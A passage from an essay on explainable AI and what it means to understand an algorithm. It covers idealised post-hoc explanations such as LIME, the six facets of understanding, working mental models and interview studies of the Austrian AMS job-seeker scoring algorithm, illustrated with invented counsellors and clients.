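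3. An explanation with both of these faults probably gives no significant understanding.
4. So post-hoc explanations give no significant understanding.

The first two premises are true. The reply is that the third is false, because scientists routinely learn from models with both faults. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they never interacted. They do, and a more complicated equation accounts for this. But the simple law is roughly right over a wide range of conditions, and a student who learns it understands gases better than before.

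Some idealisations are further from the truth. Vampire bats feed hungry neighbours with blood from their own hunt, which is puzzling if evolution rewards selfishness. Biologists explain it with a model in which bats that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions are false, but they remove the effects of chance, making the advantage of returning favours easier to see.

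The same defence applies to LIME, a widely used method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. LIME takes one input, such as a photograph, and makes many altered copies of it, for example by greying out different regions. It runs the black box on every copy and fits a simple linear model to the results, prioritising the copies closest to the original. The regions with large weights in the linear model are the explanation.

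LIME's designers tried it on a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies, and found that the classifier was relying on snow in the background. LIME's linear model worked nothing like the classifier. But anyone who saw the explanation learned something true about the classifier and could predict that it would fail on a husky in the snow, which seems to count as at least some understanding.

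Páez reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of explanation. Philosophers traditionally require an explanation to be true, and Páez thinks nobody can meet this requirement for an opaque model's decisions. Páez therefore argues that XAI should aim at understanding, which people can get from representations that are not literally true. For example, an engineer can use Newton's physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, although the theory is strictly false. Páez calls such representations "true enough" for their purpose, a phrase borrowed from Catherine Elgin.

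### How much fidelity is enough?

Rudin requires complete fidelity. She suggests calling anything less a "summary of predictions" or a "trend", so that nobody mistakes it for an account of how the model works. Defenders of LIME ask for high fidelity, but only for cases close to the one being explained. Páez sets three conditions for a simplified model: a good enough fit to the original, enough information about its limitations, and a form that the intended user can understand. None of them gives a numerical threshold below complete fidelity, and a single threshold probably could not work for every purpose.

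The condition about limitations answers part of Rudin's 90% argument, because an explanation that is wrong in a tenth of cases is much more useful when its users know which cases those are. If Jonas knew that his rule fails for women, he could rely on it for men with an apprenticeship and an earlier case, and look up everyone else.

However, this is also where the comparison with science is weakest. Physicists know when the ideal gas law fails. A person who receives an explanation from LIME usually doesn't know when it fails, and experts may not know either. Different methods can pick out different features as the most important for the same decision, and people can manipulate some methods into giving misleading explanations. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees with the defenders that science has never demanded strict fidelity to the truth, but she asks when a departure from the truth is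 a successful idealisation and when it is a deceptive distortion. She proposes evaluating the norms and practices around a model's limitations and the context in which people use it, as well as its fidelity.

Páez has doubts about LIME too, so the two replies agree less than they may seem to. He thinks people who change inputs and watch the outputs learn generalisations that may not hold for the next case. In his view, they need some grasp of how the whole model works to understand why it made a decision, so he prefers a simplified model of the entire system. Judging by the wolf classifier, this requirement seems too strict, at least for finding faults.

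A simplification that contains no false statements can still be too coarse for a task. In Schmude and colleagues' *Better Together?*, rough feature weights hid the exact ones that a task required. The published AMS weights show how this can happen. Suppose Eva reads that care obligations and her district each lower her score "slightly". Both statements are true, but she can't learn from them that she would have to lose both deductions to reach the "high" group, which Petra worked out from the exact weights.

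The reply fails most clearly when someone is owed a reason for a decision about them. Defenders of idealised explanations accept that if a bank tells an applicant her income was too low, her income must have driven the decision. A rule that is right about most people doesn't guarantee that the reason it gives any one of them is the real one. Jonas's rule gives a fair picture of the 48 job-seekers as a group, but he can't use it to tell Eva why she isn't "high", because the rule rates her "high".

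It also fails when people use an explanation of a model to draw conclusions about the world. Oh and Jin argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it do not together justify a claim about how the phenomenon is structured. They can suggest hypotheses, but researchers need outside evidence to support them. For example, a faithful account of the AMS formula would show that an earlier AMS case raises the score, but advising Eva to register more often would still be a mistake.

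On balance, the third premise of the rationalisation objection looks false as a general claim, because people can learn a good deal from an imperfect imitation of a model. But Rudin's practical advice still holds. When a model that people can follow performs as well as a black box, they have little reason to risk a misleading explanation, especially if they have to justify individual decisions.

### Complex systems with simple behaviour

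A complicated model isn't always hard to understand without help, though both sides in this dispute assume it is. A person can usually predict whether a large language model will classify a post as political, even though the model has billions of internal numbers and works nothing like a brain. The person already has the concept of politics, so they don't need a simplified copy of the model.

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, turn this observation into a theory. They claim that people can accurately predict an algorithm's behaviour if and only if it meets three criteria:

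- It is available, which means that the concept behind it comes easily to mind. Ranking posts by likes is available, and ranking them by commas is not.
- It is compact, so that people can treat its behaviour as one concept. Sorting by date is compact, but a mixture of likes, toxicity and date is not.
- It is aligned, so that the algorithm and the person apply the concept in the same way. A classifier of "caring" posts that makes many mistakes is not aligned.

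Compactness concerns how briefly someone could describe the behaviour, and the number of calculations inside the algorithm is not among the criteria. Popowski and colleagues suggest measuring compactness with minimum description length, which Queloz and Beckmann also use.

They tested the theory on 1,250 people in the United States and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Each participant spent at least a minute studying a feed ranked by one of the algorithms, with no description of how the algorithm worked. Participants then answered ten practice questions with feedback and 30 test questions without it. For each question, they saw two new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher, so guessing would give about 50% correct answers.

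Participants averaged 85% correct on the five algorithms that met all three criteria and 54% on the other 20. The lowest result in the first group was 79.6%, and the highest in the second was 61.6%. Complexity made little difference. The algorithms that participants predicted well included a count of likes, a deep-learning model that detects toxic language, and two rankings by the language model GPT-4o, one for writing quality and one for how factual a post sounds. Participants failed to predict simple counts of commas and first-person pronouns. Only the combination of all three criteria had a statistically significant effect.

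The experiment supports the "if" half of the claim, but the test was fairly easy. Each question paired a post from the top eighth of the ranking with one from the bottom eighth, so participants never had to compare posts with similar rankings. The researchers also decided themselves which algorithms met which criteria. The definition of alignment comes close to assuming the result, because an algorithm counts as aligned when people who apply the right concept would agree with it.

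The "only if" claim is more doubtful. An earlier version of the study included an algorithm that divided likes by views. The researchers had classed it as not compact, but people predicted it significantly better than chance. Many of them were using other patterns that correlated with the ratio, and accuracy fell in a follow-up that used posts without those patterns. The researchers report that they then left the algorithm out of the final study, partly because of these correlations and partly because a formula with two features is a borderline case for compactness. But real feeds are full of such correlations, so people may often predict an algorithm that fails one of the criteria.

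The claim works better as a theory of when people find the right concept. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants described the algorithm correctly or nearly so, and 125 of those 133 had an algorithm that met all three criteria. Participants whose description matched the algorithm completely got 97.5% of the questions right, so people who found the concept rarely had trouble applying it.

This suggests that explanations can help in a modest way. The participants received none. If someone had told the comma group what to look for, most of them could presumably have counted commas, so a single sentence would have made the algorithm available to them. A sentence would help less with the AMS formula. People expect education and gender to matter, but they don't expect repeated unemployment to raise the score, and no familiar concept combines the nine characteristics.

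Some participants also predicted well without finding the concept. One, whose algorithm combined likes, retweets and views, put the post with fewer words first and got 87% right. Two others, whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns, gave a lower rank to posts that were 15, 16 or 17 days old and got nearly every answer right. With a different batch of posts, they would probably have done no better than chance.

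## What are the six facets of understanding, and do people show them when learning about an AI system?

Petra can work out any client's score, but she may not be able to explain it in a way Eva can follow, or predict how Eva will react. The third definition on Schmude and colleagues' list counts these abilities as parts of understanding too. It comes from Wiggins and McTighe's *Understanding by Design*, a book for teachers first published in 1998. Their six "facets" of understanding are part of a method for planning lessons, and are easier to understand with that method in mind.

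### Planning lessons backwards

Bowen (2017) writes in a guide to the method for university teachers that instructors typically plan forwards. They choose the learning activities, build assessments around them, and then look for connections to the goals of the course. Wiggins and McTighe describe two habits that leave students unable to say what the point of a lesson is or what it should help them do. Filling lessons with activities is more common with younger children, while trying to cover all the material is more common in secondary schools and colleges.

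Both activity and coverage occur in XAI. An interactive page full of sliders is an activity if it gives the user no question to answer. Publishing AMS's table of 81,000 rows would have been coverage.

In backward design, teachers first decide what students should be able to do, then what evidence would show that they can do it, and only then what to teach. ASCD, which published Wiggins and McTighe's book, reported that the two told teachers at one of their talks to "think like an assessor".

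Suppose AMS had planned its training this way. The desired outcome might be that a counsellor can spot a score that should be overruled and justify the change. For evidence, a trainer could give her 20 old cases, including a few with something the formula ignores, such as a father's care obligations. The trainer would design the lessons last and include only what helps with such cases. He or she might well spend more time on what the formula leaves out than on its weights.

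The facets belong to the second stage, where teachers choose the evidence. Jay McTighe's *UbD White Paper* (2024) describes them as possible indicators of understanding, which students show when they make sense of what they have learned and apply it to new situations without help.

### The six facets and the three barriers

The definitions below combine the wording of a teaching guide from the publisher McGraw Hill with the summary that Schmude and colleagues used. The examples are invented.

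| Facet | What the learner can do | AMS example |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Put an idea in their own words, justify it and connect it to others | A counsellor tells Eva that her care obligations and district together keep her out of the "high" group |
| Interpret | Make sense of something through a story, image or analogy | He compares the score to a weather forecast: about 61 in 100 people like Eva would find work, but nobody knows if she is one of them |
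| Apply | Use and adapt knowledge in new situations | He works out whether an apprenticeship would lift an unfamiliar client above the cutoff |
| Take perspective | See the big picture and examine other points of view critically | He points out that a "high" score saves AMS money but may cost a job-seeker a training course |
| Empathise | Sense what another person feels and values, even if it seems odd | He sees why Eva may find the deduction for women insulting, although a lower score could bring her more help |
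| Self-reflect | Notice how their own beliefs and habits shape or limit their understanding | He realises he had assumed that repeated unemployment always lowers a score, and checks his other hunches |

Taking perspective and empathising are easy to confuse. In this framework, taking perspective means standing back to compare viewpoints, while empathising means trying to see things from inside one of them. However, *Teaching Empathy in Software Engineering Education in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites work that treats perspective-taking as a component of empathy.

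The name of the last facet has also changed. Wiggins and McTighe originally called it "self-knowledge", which includes knowing what one doesn't know. McTighe's white paper uses "self-assess", and Schmude and colleagues use "self-reflect". The choice of word affects what a researcher will count as showing this facet, because a person can reflect on her own life without finding any gap in her knowledge.

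Each facet covers a wide range of abilities. *Performance Verbs Based upon the Six Facets* (Wiggins and McTighe, 2000), a list of verbs for writing classroom tasks, lists "predict", "teach" and "design" under explanation. But people can do one of these without the others. In the experiment with ranked Twitter/X posts, some participants predicted an algorithm's choices well but described the algorithm incorrectly.

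Wiggins and McTighe describe three barriers: forgetting, being unable to use what one has learned, and not knowing that one doesn't understand. SERC, a website for science teachers, lists three similar failures, which it calls amnesia, inertia and fantasia. Fantasia is slightly more specific than the third barrier, because it means that students return to wrong ideas they had before the course. Karl, who believes that every earlier AMS registration lowers the score, could sit through a lecture on the weights and go back to that belief a week later.

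The barriers need different remedies. A summary card would help a counsellor who has forgotten the cutoff, and practice would help one who can't apply it. Neither would help Karl much unless he first misjudges a client and discovers the mistake.

### Backward design in explainable AI

In *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022) argued that XAI researchers often propose a technique for explaining models and then test whether anyone finds it useful, working in the same order as teachers who plan forwards. They suggested treating many, if not all, of the field's goals as goals for human learning. For example, someone who debugs a model may need to take it apart, while someone who makes decisions with it may gain more from learning to recognise when it is unreliable.

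They also objected to the expectation that an explanation should work instantly and with little effort. Some abilities take practice and feedback.

In the proposed process, researchers and the people affected agree on learning objectives, then on ways of measuring them, then on activities. They use the measurements to revise all three. Learners help choose the measures by saying what they would do differently if they had met an objective.

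The researchers used the example of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which has helped staff at a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania prioritise reports of maltreatment since 2016. In earlier interviews, they had found that staff had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool. Staff also judged whether a child was safe now, while the tool predicted indirect signs of risk much further ahead.

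Kawakami and colleagues sketched two training exercises. In one, workers decide historical cases while seeing the tool's predictions, and get immediate feedback. In the other, they guess the tool's score for a case and see how close they came.

Their proposal is most useful for measurement when it comes to choosing the feedback for the first exercise. Trainers who grade workers by the outcome that the tool predicts assume that workers should learn to decide as the tool does. AMS would make the same mistake if it graded counsellors on whether they can guess who will find 90 days of work, when their job is to decide who needs help.

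In *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023) built on this work and concluded that designers who start from what people need to learn may find that nobody needs an explanation of the algorithm. In some applications, it could be enough to tell people about a model's limitations or let them try it out.

Kawakami and colleagues presented a plan and some sketches, but no results from learners. They took only backward design from Wiggins and McTighe, not the six facets.

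### Thirty people learn about the AMS algorithm

Schmude and colleagues used the facets in their 2023 study. They recruited 30 people, mostly at two cafés, a car repair garage and an employment office. Five worked in public employment or similar institutions and five were looking for work. Twenty-two had a university degree.

Everyone received an explanation built on the same flowchart, which follows an invented job-seeker called Hannah through the calculation of her scores until she lands in the "medium" group and an employee confirms the result. Ten people received each of three versions:

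- **Text:** written comments accompanied the flowchart, and participants read at their own pace and asked questions at the end.
- **Dialogue:** the researcher explained each part aloud, and participants could ask questions at any time.
- **Interactive page:** participants clicked on buttons to open written descriptions, and asked questions at the end.

The participants then worked on two sets of tasks. For the first, they read about three job-seekers, proposed measures to help each one, and estimated their chances of short-term and long-term employment. Then they saw the algorithm's score and the employee's decision, and said whether each was fair.

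For the second set, participants explained to the researcher how the algorithm would handle a new case, a woman with care obligations. They then saw a similar job-seeker with a better score, a man without care obligations, and had to say why the two differed. The pair was much like Eva and her male counterpart. Participants couldn't look back at the explanation during any of this. They then discussed in an interview whether society should use the algorithm.

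The researchers coded the answers, which means they attached labels to passages of each interview. In the first pass, they based the labels on what people said and ended up with 18 categories for understanding and 18 for views on fairness. The understanding categories included how detailed an answer was, whether it drew on personal experience, and whether something had hindered understanding.

In the second pass, the researchers started from the six facets, divided them into 21 codes according to the mental processes each facet involves, and went through the interviews again. Doing both passes let them check whether the facets missed anything they had already noticed. Most of the labels from the first pass fitted under one of the facets.

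### What the participants showed

All six facets appeared in the interviews, but no participant showed all six. Several participants combined up to four in one answer, which Schmude and colleagues took as a sign of higher understanding.

The researchers called explaining, applying and taking perspective "analytical" facets, and interpreting, empathising and self-reflecting "emotional" ones. Participants tended towards one group or the other, depending partly on how close they were to unemployment. When asked whether AMS should score job-seekers, those looking for work tended to empathise. One of them, a 51-year-old man, objected that the scores were "just numbers" and that nobody could see from them why a person had lost their job. People who had never dealt with the agency, and knew nobody who was officially unemployed, were more likely to take perspective. A PhD student thought the score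 was good as a recommendation, because it gave the case worker something to go by, but too simple for some cases.

People who used several facets also tended to reflect on themselves. This often happened after they were asked whether AMS should use the algorithm on everyone, and then whether it should use it on them. People whose two answers differed often started to examine their own beliefs unprompted. One researcher said that a score would not hurt her, since she was well educated and had nobody to care for, but that she would not want one if she were less privileged. The association partly follows from the definition of "higher understanding", because self-reflection is itself one of the facets that count towards it.

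The text group faced more and deeper barriers than the other groups. A 24-year-old car mechanic said he found it hard to understand such things just by reading. Of the 20 people who got the dialogue or the interactive page, only one would have preferred text. The dialogue group spoke more and did more interpreting, empathising and self-reflecting.

Forgetting was common in all groups, as expected when people work from memory. It was more common among people with less education, who also showed fewer facets. But Schmude and colleagues also report that demographic background did not seem to affect whether someone could combine several facets, which is hard to reconcile with the education finding without numbers.

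The researchers found few people who didn't realise they had failed to understand. They suspect they missed some, because to an observer this barrier looks much like being unable to apply what one has learned.

All 30 participants could say something about whether the algorithm was fair, but those who had met barriers said much less. The mechanic in the text group called one classification fair because he had thought the same. Another mechanic, a 26-year-old in the dialogue group, considered the job-seeker's problems, the state of the labour market after the pandemic, and that the employee might be new and inexperienced. Some participants who showed several facets still refused to judge fairness, holding that an algorithm can't be fair or unfair.

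### How far the results can be trusted

Readers can't tell how large these differences were, for example whether the dialogue group empathised twice as often as the text group or only slightly more. In a short companion paper, *Applying Interdisciplinary Frameworks to Understand Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) present the facets as a heatmap, with darker shades for more frequent use, and say they left out the counts on purpose. Some qualitative researchers defend this practice because counts can suggest more precision than 30 conversations support. The results also depend heavily on the coders' judgement, and the main text of the study doesn't report how often they agreed.

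The amount of talk is a more serious problem. A person who speaks for longer has more chances to show each facet, even if she understands no more than someone who says little. Schmude and colleagues mention this as a possible cause, along with the chance to ask questions and the personal contact. Extra information is a less likely cause, because participants seldom asked more than four or five short factual questions, mostly about secondary details.

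Participants may also have learned about the algorithm by explaining it aloud in the second set of tasks, which was meant to test their understanding. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty cite research in which people learned more from producing explanations than from receiving them.

The groups differed in other ways that could account for much of the result. According to the study's list of participants, the average age was about 50 in the dialogue group, 33 in the text group and 34 in the interactive group. Three of the four people whose occupation was listed as "job-seeking" were in the dialogue group, as were three of the five employment professionals. So six of the ten people who got the dialogue had a direct connection to the subject, compared with one in the text group and two in the interactive group. Job-seekers tended to empathise, and the dialogue group empathised more, but the same few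 people may have produced both findings.

The study also had no group that received no explanation. The employment professionals could discuss the use of such an algorithm before hearing the explanation, because they had come across automated tools at work. They probably already had some of the understanding that the coders found afterwards.

One of the two kinds of material that didn't fit the framework was strong value statements, such as an application trainer's view that algorithms have no place in this field. Schmude and colleagues thought "interpret" came closest, but they took that facet to be about stories and analogies. The verb list from 2000 would have allowed a broader reading, because it puts "critique", "evaluate" and "judge" under interpretation. The list also casts doubt on their description of interpretation as an "emotional" facet.

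The other was the difference between understanding the algorithm and understanding the employment service. This difference matters even for an answer that the researchers singled out for combining three facets. A participant disagreed with the algorithm's low score for Harald, an older job-seeker. He argued that restaurants were short of staff, so employers would overlook Harald's age and value his experience. The answer is thoughtful and may well be right, but nearly all of it is about the labour market, and he could have given it knowing only that the algorithm had scored Harald low.

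A missing facet is also hard to interpret. Schmude and colleagues read Wiggins and McTighe as saying that successful understanding must show all six. By that standard, none of the 30 participants, including the professionals, understood the algorithm. If the facets are only indicators, as McTighe's white paper describes them, a missing one may mean that no question prompted it. For example, someone asked whether a score is fair has little reason to invent an analogy. A test of all six would therefore need at least one task for each.

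Wiggins said that to show they can explain something, students need to justify it as they would in defending a dissertation. He expected scheduling to be an obstacle, and ASCD's *Understanding by Design* (1998) quotes his remark that people who worry about calendars "freak out" at the words "oral exam". The 2023 study was in effect 30 oral exams, and an employment agency could hardly examine every counsellor this way, let alone every job-seeker.

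### Does empathy count as understanding a machine?

The AMS formula has no point of view, so counting empathy or reflection on one's own life as understanding it may seem odd.

Few people need to understand the scoring formula alone. Counsellors and job-seekers deal with a whole system, which includes the agency's rules, the employee who can overrule a score, and the person who has to live with the result. A counsellor who can't imagine how a client will react to the word "low" is missing something about how the system works in practice. *Algorithmic Mirror* (2025), which describes a tool for reflecting on YouTube recommendations, draws on a similarly broad framework called critical algorithmic literacy, which combines computational concepts with learning through one's own circumstances and thinking about the effects on society. Its supporters complain that ordinary AI literacy puts abstract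 knowledge ahead of everyday use.

Schmude and colleagues add an argument from education. Bloom's followers put thinking and feeling in separate taxonomies, and the 2001 revision reports the criticism that this split overlooks the emotional component of nearly every intellectual goal. Schmude and colleagues also cite research that calls metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, a very powerful predictor of learning. But a predictor of learning isn't necessarily a facet of understanding, since sleep probably predicts learning too.

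The main counterargument is that people can empathise without knowing anything about the system. The job-seeker who said the scores were "just numbers" could have said so about any scoring system, before or after an explanation. He was also speaking up for people in his own position. Wiggins and McTighe meant a harder kind of empathy, which involves finding sense in values that seem odd. For a job-seeker, that might mean seeing why an overworked counsellor would welcome a score.

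Self-reflection has a similar problem, because the label covers very different things. *Reflective Computing* (2026), a review of systems meant to help people reflect, grades reflection by depth, from describing an experience to questioning and changing how one understands it. Only 12 of the systems helped people go beyond description, while 64 stopped at recall or description and 58 didn't aim for any reflection. If researchers use a single code for "self-reflect", they can't distinguish a participant who mentions her education from one who changes her mind.

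Some recent work on explainable systems leaves out emotional facets. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines understanding as having one or more of a set of abilities, ranging from recognising something to designing it. This approach competes with the facets but partly overlaps with them. Schmude and colleagues, however, used the facets again in *Better Together?* to compare groups with individuals. In *Understanding: reframing automation and assurance*, Bloomfield (2026) recommends them as one source for engineers who must show that they understand the risks of a critical system. He lists empathising, along with explaining and predicting, as a way to demonstrate understanding, but he proposes no test based on the facets.

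Critics of the framework have mostly addressed parts of it other than the six facets. *Beyond backward design* (McCreary, 2022) questions the planning method, which had become common in university teaching centres. Chase (2007), in a commentary for *Education Week*, did not object to the idea but complained that the book stretched one sentence over 191 pages. Neither criticism settles whether there are six facets, or whether empathy should be one of them.

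To decide whether an answer shows understanding of the formula, we can reasonably ask whether it would have changed if the formula had been different. The remark about "just numbers" would not have changed, so it is no evidence that the speaker understood the formula, although it may show that he understood what it is like to be unemployed. The researcher's remark about her own privilege does depend on the formula, because she picked out education and care obligations, which both affect the score, and applied them to herself. A coder could just as well have filed her answer under "apply".

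Empathy can pass this test too. The same 51-year-old job-seeker later discussed a man of 49 whom the algorithm had put in the "low" group. He saw the man as almost like himself, and said he would already count him as over 50 and give him the extra support. He complained that the algorithm just sees the number 49. The job-seeker had noticed a real effect of the rule that gives extra support to people over 50, and empathy seems to have led him to it. The PhD student, who discussed the same case analytically, didn't mention this effect in the answer the study quotes. An interviewer could have followed up by asking the job-seeker what would happen to the man on his next birthday.

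The case for self-reflection is strongest when it means knowing the limits of one's own understanding, as Wiggins and McTighe first used the term. A counsellor who knows she can't judge scores for seasonal workers can ask a colleague about them. A researcher could test for this by asking participants which cases they feel least sure about and comparing their answers with the cases they get wrong.

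## When is a working mental model good enough?

A counsellor who knows which scores she can't judge doesn't fully understand the AMS system, but she may understand it well enough for her work. The fourth definition on Schmude and colleagues' list, the "working" mental model, allows for this.

### Models that people run in their heads

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that people carry a small-scale model of the world in their heads and try out actions on it before they act. Philip Johnson-Laird later built a theory of reasoning on this idea. Suppose someone hears that the fork is to the left of the plate and the knife is to the right. According to Johnson-Laird, she pictures the arrangement and sees that the fork is to the left of the knife, without applying any rule of logic. To check a conclusion, she has to look for another arrangement that fits everything she heard but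 makes the conclusion false. People can keep only a few arrangements in mind, so they often settle for the first one.

Donald Norman watched people use pocket calculators and found that their mental models were incomplete. People forgot parts of their models or confused one calculator with another. Some pressed the "clear" key several times because an extra press was easier than remembering what the first one did. Norman concluded that a mental model doesn't have to be technically accurate, but it has to work for the person who uses it.

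A person "runs" a mental model by imagining a change to one part and predicting what follows. If the prediction is wrong, she has a reason to revise the model. *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations* (Schaffer, Terfloth and colleagues, 2024) summarises research on how such models develop. People first identify the parts of a system and then learn how the parts affect one another. When a model fails, they add correct information or discard what was wrong.

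### What people do with a gap

Frank Keil, the psychologist behind the fourth definition, has asked how people manage with such sketchy models. *Explanation and Understanding* (Keil, 2006) describes explanations as necessarily incomplete, with gaps that are hard to notice. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) reports that people who try to explain a cylinder lock, a flush toilet or a bicycle may come up with only one or two correct parts, and may connect even those wrongly. They often don't realise how little they know until they try, a mistake psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

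Scientists also have gaps in their understanding. Most cognitive scientists who use brain scanners have only a modest grasp of how the signals become results, so they trust specialists in the physics and the computing. An expert on cell movement depends on an expert in microscopy, who depends on one in optics. Keil thinks science works because of these chains of deference, and laypeople make sense of the world in a similar way.

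Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, an interview study of what people want to know about AI systems, draw a procedure from Keil and other cognitive scientists:

1. An explanation draws a person's attention to a gap in what she understands.
2. She fills the gap with new information, hands it to someone who knows (which they call "outsourcing"), or decides that it is irrelevant.
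3. She carries on until she feels she has a working understanding.

Outsourcing takes some skill, because a person has to sense whether there is anything for an expert to know. Keil points out that if a dozen people with a new strain of flu had all been wearing striped shirts, nobody would look for an expert on people in striped shirts, but if they all had diabetes, a diabetes expert might well help.

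Children learn to make this distinction early. In a preliminary study, Keil asked 25 adults and 77 children to rate how much various subjects, such as dogs that are good at hunting and dogs with red collars, required an expert. Kindergartners could make the distinction only for human-made things like cars and books. Second graders could also make it for living things and for natural phenomena such as clouds, and fourth graders came close to adults. So people can often tell that a subject has experts even when they know almost nothing about it.

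### Karl corrects his model

Karl, one of the invented counsellors, still believes that every earlier registration with AMS lowers the score. Suppose he has a practice version of the system. He deletes the one earlier registration from Eva's record and predicts that her score will rise above 61%, but it falls to 45%.

Karl doesn't know how much a registration counts for, so he looks up the published weights and finds that one adds 0.65. He also doesn't know why people with an earlier registration should find work more easily, but he leaves that question to the statisticians who built the formula. He can't say how a sum of 0.43 becomes 61% either, but his screen always shows the percentage, so he decides that the curve doesn't matter to him. His new model is that earlier registrations help. It gives the right answer for Eva, so he stops looking.

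A month later he meets Ines, whose record matches Eva's except that her earlier registration lasted eight months. Karl expects 61% again. Her score is 41%, because the formula deducts 0.80 for an earlier case of six months or more, bringing her sum to −0.37. Karl revises his model once more, and now believes that short spells out of work raise the score while long ones lower it.

Each of Karl's choices was reasonable when he made it, but he delegated the question whose answer would have helped him most. If he had learned that the bonus may come from seasonal workers, he might have guessed that an eight-month spell was different. People have to decide whether a gap in their understanding matters before they know what would fill it, so they will sometimes leave an important one unfilled.

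Karl was also lucky to meet a client who didn't fit his model, and to have predicted her score before looking at it. A counsellor who reads the score first can usually find a reason for 41% as easily as for 61%, and will learn nothing from the case.

### Three ways of asking why

The gaps people notice depend partly on the kind of explanation they want. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described several "stances", or strategies for predicting what something will do. Schmude and colleagues use three of them to sort people's questions about AI systems.

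| Stance | Why an alarm clock rings | What a person might ask about the AMS score |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | A circuit connected the power source to the buzzer | Which characteristics go into the sum, and with what weights? |
| Design | Its function is to ring at the set time | What is a counsellor supposed to do with the score, and how can she correct it? |
| Intentional | Its owner wants enough time before leaving for work | What does AMS hope to achieve by scoring people? |

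The design stance saves a lot of effort. Someone who recognises an alarm clock can set it for seven and expect a noise at seven without knowing anything about its circuits. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, note that this prediction doesn't depend on the clock's internal workings. But it assumes that the clock is working properly. A counsellor who knows only what the AMS score is for can tell a "medium" client which support to expect, but she has little basis for judging a score that looks wrong.

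Explanations that appeal to a purpose can also sound right when they are false. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe an experiment in which adults accepted such an explanation only if they thought the feature probably wouldn't exist without its effect. For example, it makes sense to say that fawns have white spots to hide them from predators, because they probably wouldn't have spots if spots didn't hide them. The AMS formula deducts 0.15 for care obligations. The size of that deduction comes from past cases and would be the same whether or not it helped mothers, so it would be wrong to say, as someone might, that the formula deducts 0.15 so that mothers get more help.

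Dennett's intentional stance means treating a system itself as if it had beliefs and aims, as people do when they play chess against a computer. Schmude and colleagues use the term more loosely, for questions about the aims and values of the people behind a system. Their version suits the AMS score better, because it is the agency, not the formula, that has aims.

### Twenty-four people question two systems

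For *Information That Matters*, Schmude and colleagues interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, recruited mainly through an employment agency and at a housing complex for retired people. Half considered the AMS algorithm, and the other half considered a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls and also records sleep, movement and eating. Some participants, such as job counsellors and care workers, might have used the system at work, while others, such as job-seekers and retired people, might have had it used on them.

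The participants imagined they were voting in a small citizens' referendum on whether to adopt the system. The researcher answered whatever they asked instead of presenting a prepared explanation. They had 15 minutes to ask their own questions and another 15 with a list of questions that earlier researchers had collected from AI developers and designers. They then approved the wristband by 11 votes to one and rejected the AMS algorithm by six to five, with one abstention.

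This is close to Keil's procedure, because participants chose for themselves which gaps to fill. Without the list, they tended to ask about design and intentions. Many of the technical questions came up only once they had the list, which they said was useful because they hadn't considered those angles. The list also revealed gaps that participants could hardly have noticed themselves, because they lacked the concepts to describe them. One job-seeker, for example, read a question about the data a system "was trained on" and didn't see how training differed from input.

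Even so, several participants said at the end that they were missing something but couldn't say what. They blamed their weak mathematics, their lack of preparation, the pressure of the interview, or not having seen the system in use. Schmude and colleagues call these gaps "blind spots".

Participants also had trouble judging how much they understood. Before asking any questions, only four of the 24 said they did not understand the system well. One retired person based a high rating on late-night media coverage of AI, and others talked about the job market or digitisation in general. After asking their questions, four participants rated their understanding higher than before, six rated it lower, and most gave the same rating. One job-seeker said the conversation had made them realise that they didn't understand the system.

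A lower rating may be a sign of progress if the person has discovered how much there is to know. But Schmude and colleagues didn't test what participants had learned, so nobody can say whose rating was more accurate. Nine participants became more confident in their decision, but confidence didn't rise in step with understanding.

Several people tried to outsource the problem by asking what the agency's employees, their families or younger people thought, and one asked whether the researcher would have voted yes. Karl left only a factual question to statisticians, whereas someone who asks how to vote also hands over a judgement about values. Schmude and colleagues warn that people can become too dependent on whoever they trust, but they also see outsourcing as a reason to explain systems to groups and to work with the civil society organisations that already advise people on money and legal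 problems.

A few participants lost interest in understanding the system. After all the explanations, one job-seeker still thought that the AMS algorithm served the agency's interests and not the job-seeker's. Under Keil's procedure, people who give up have finished, because they have judged every remaining gap irrelevant, but it would be strange to say they understand the system.

The study's summary reports that participants who perceived high risks asked about the intentions behind a system, while those who perceived low risks asked how it operates. The evidence is a comparison between the two systems. Participants generally saw the wristband as low in risk and high in benefit, while their opinions of the AMS algorithm covered every combination of risk and benefit. Of 31 questions about practical operation, 30 were about the wristband. But people who have to wear a device will ask whether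 it is safe in the shower, whatever they think of its risks. A better test would compare people who disagree about the risks of the same system.

The evidence is clearer that answers changed how people saw the risks. In one case, a question about how a system worked led to one about values. A job counsellor asked what "regional labour market" meant in the AMS formula. The researcher explained that it was intended to show how many jobs were available but also stood in for where a person lived, and the counsellor called this discriminatory.

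### Explainers who stop early

The person giving an explanation also has to decide when to stop. Schaffer and colleagues studied nine students who had learned the board game Quarto and then explained it to someone else. In Quarto, players try to complete a row of four pieces that share a feature, and each player chooses the piece the opponent must place. The students had to explain the game without having it in front of them, and their goal was for the listener to be able to win.

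The researchers interviewed the explainers before and after the explanation. They also replayed scenes from a video of the explanation and asked what the listener had and hadn't known at each point. By the end, most explainers thought their listener understood the game fairly well, but had no clear picture of what the game looked like and might not know what to do in a particular situation. They generally felt that no more explanation was needed, because some details didn't matter much and others would make sense only once the listener played.

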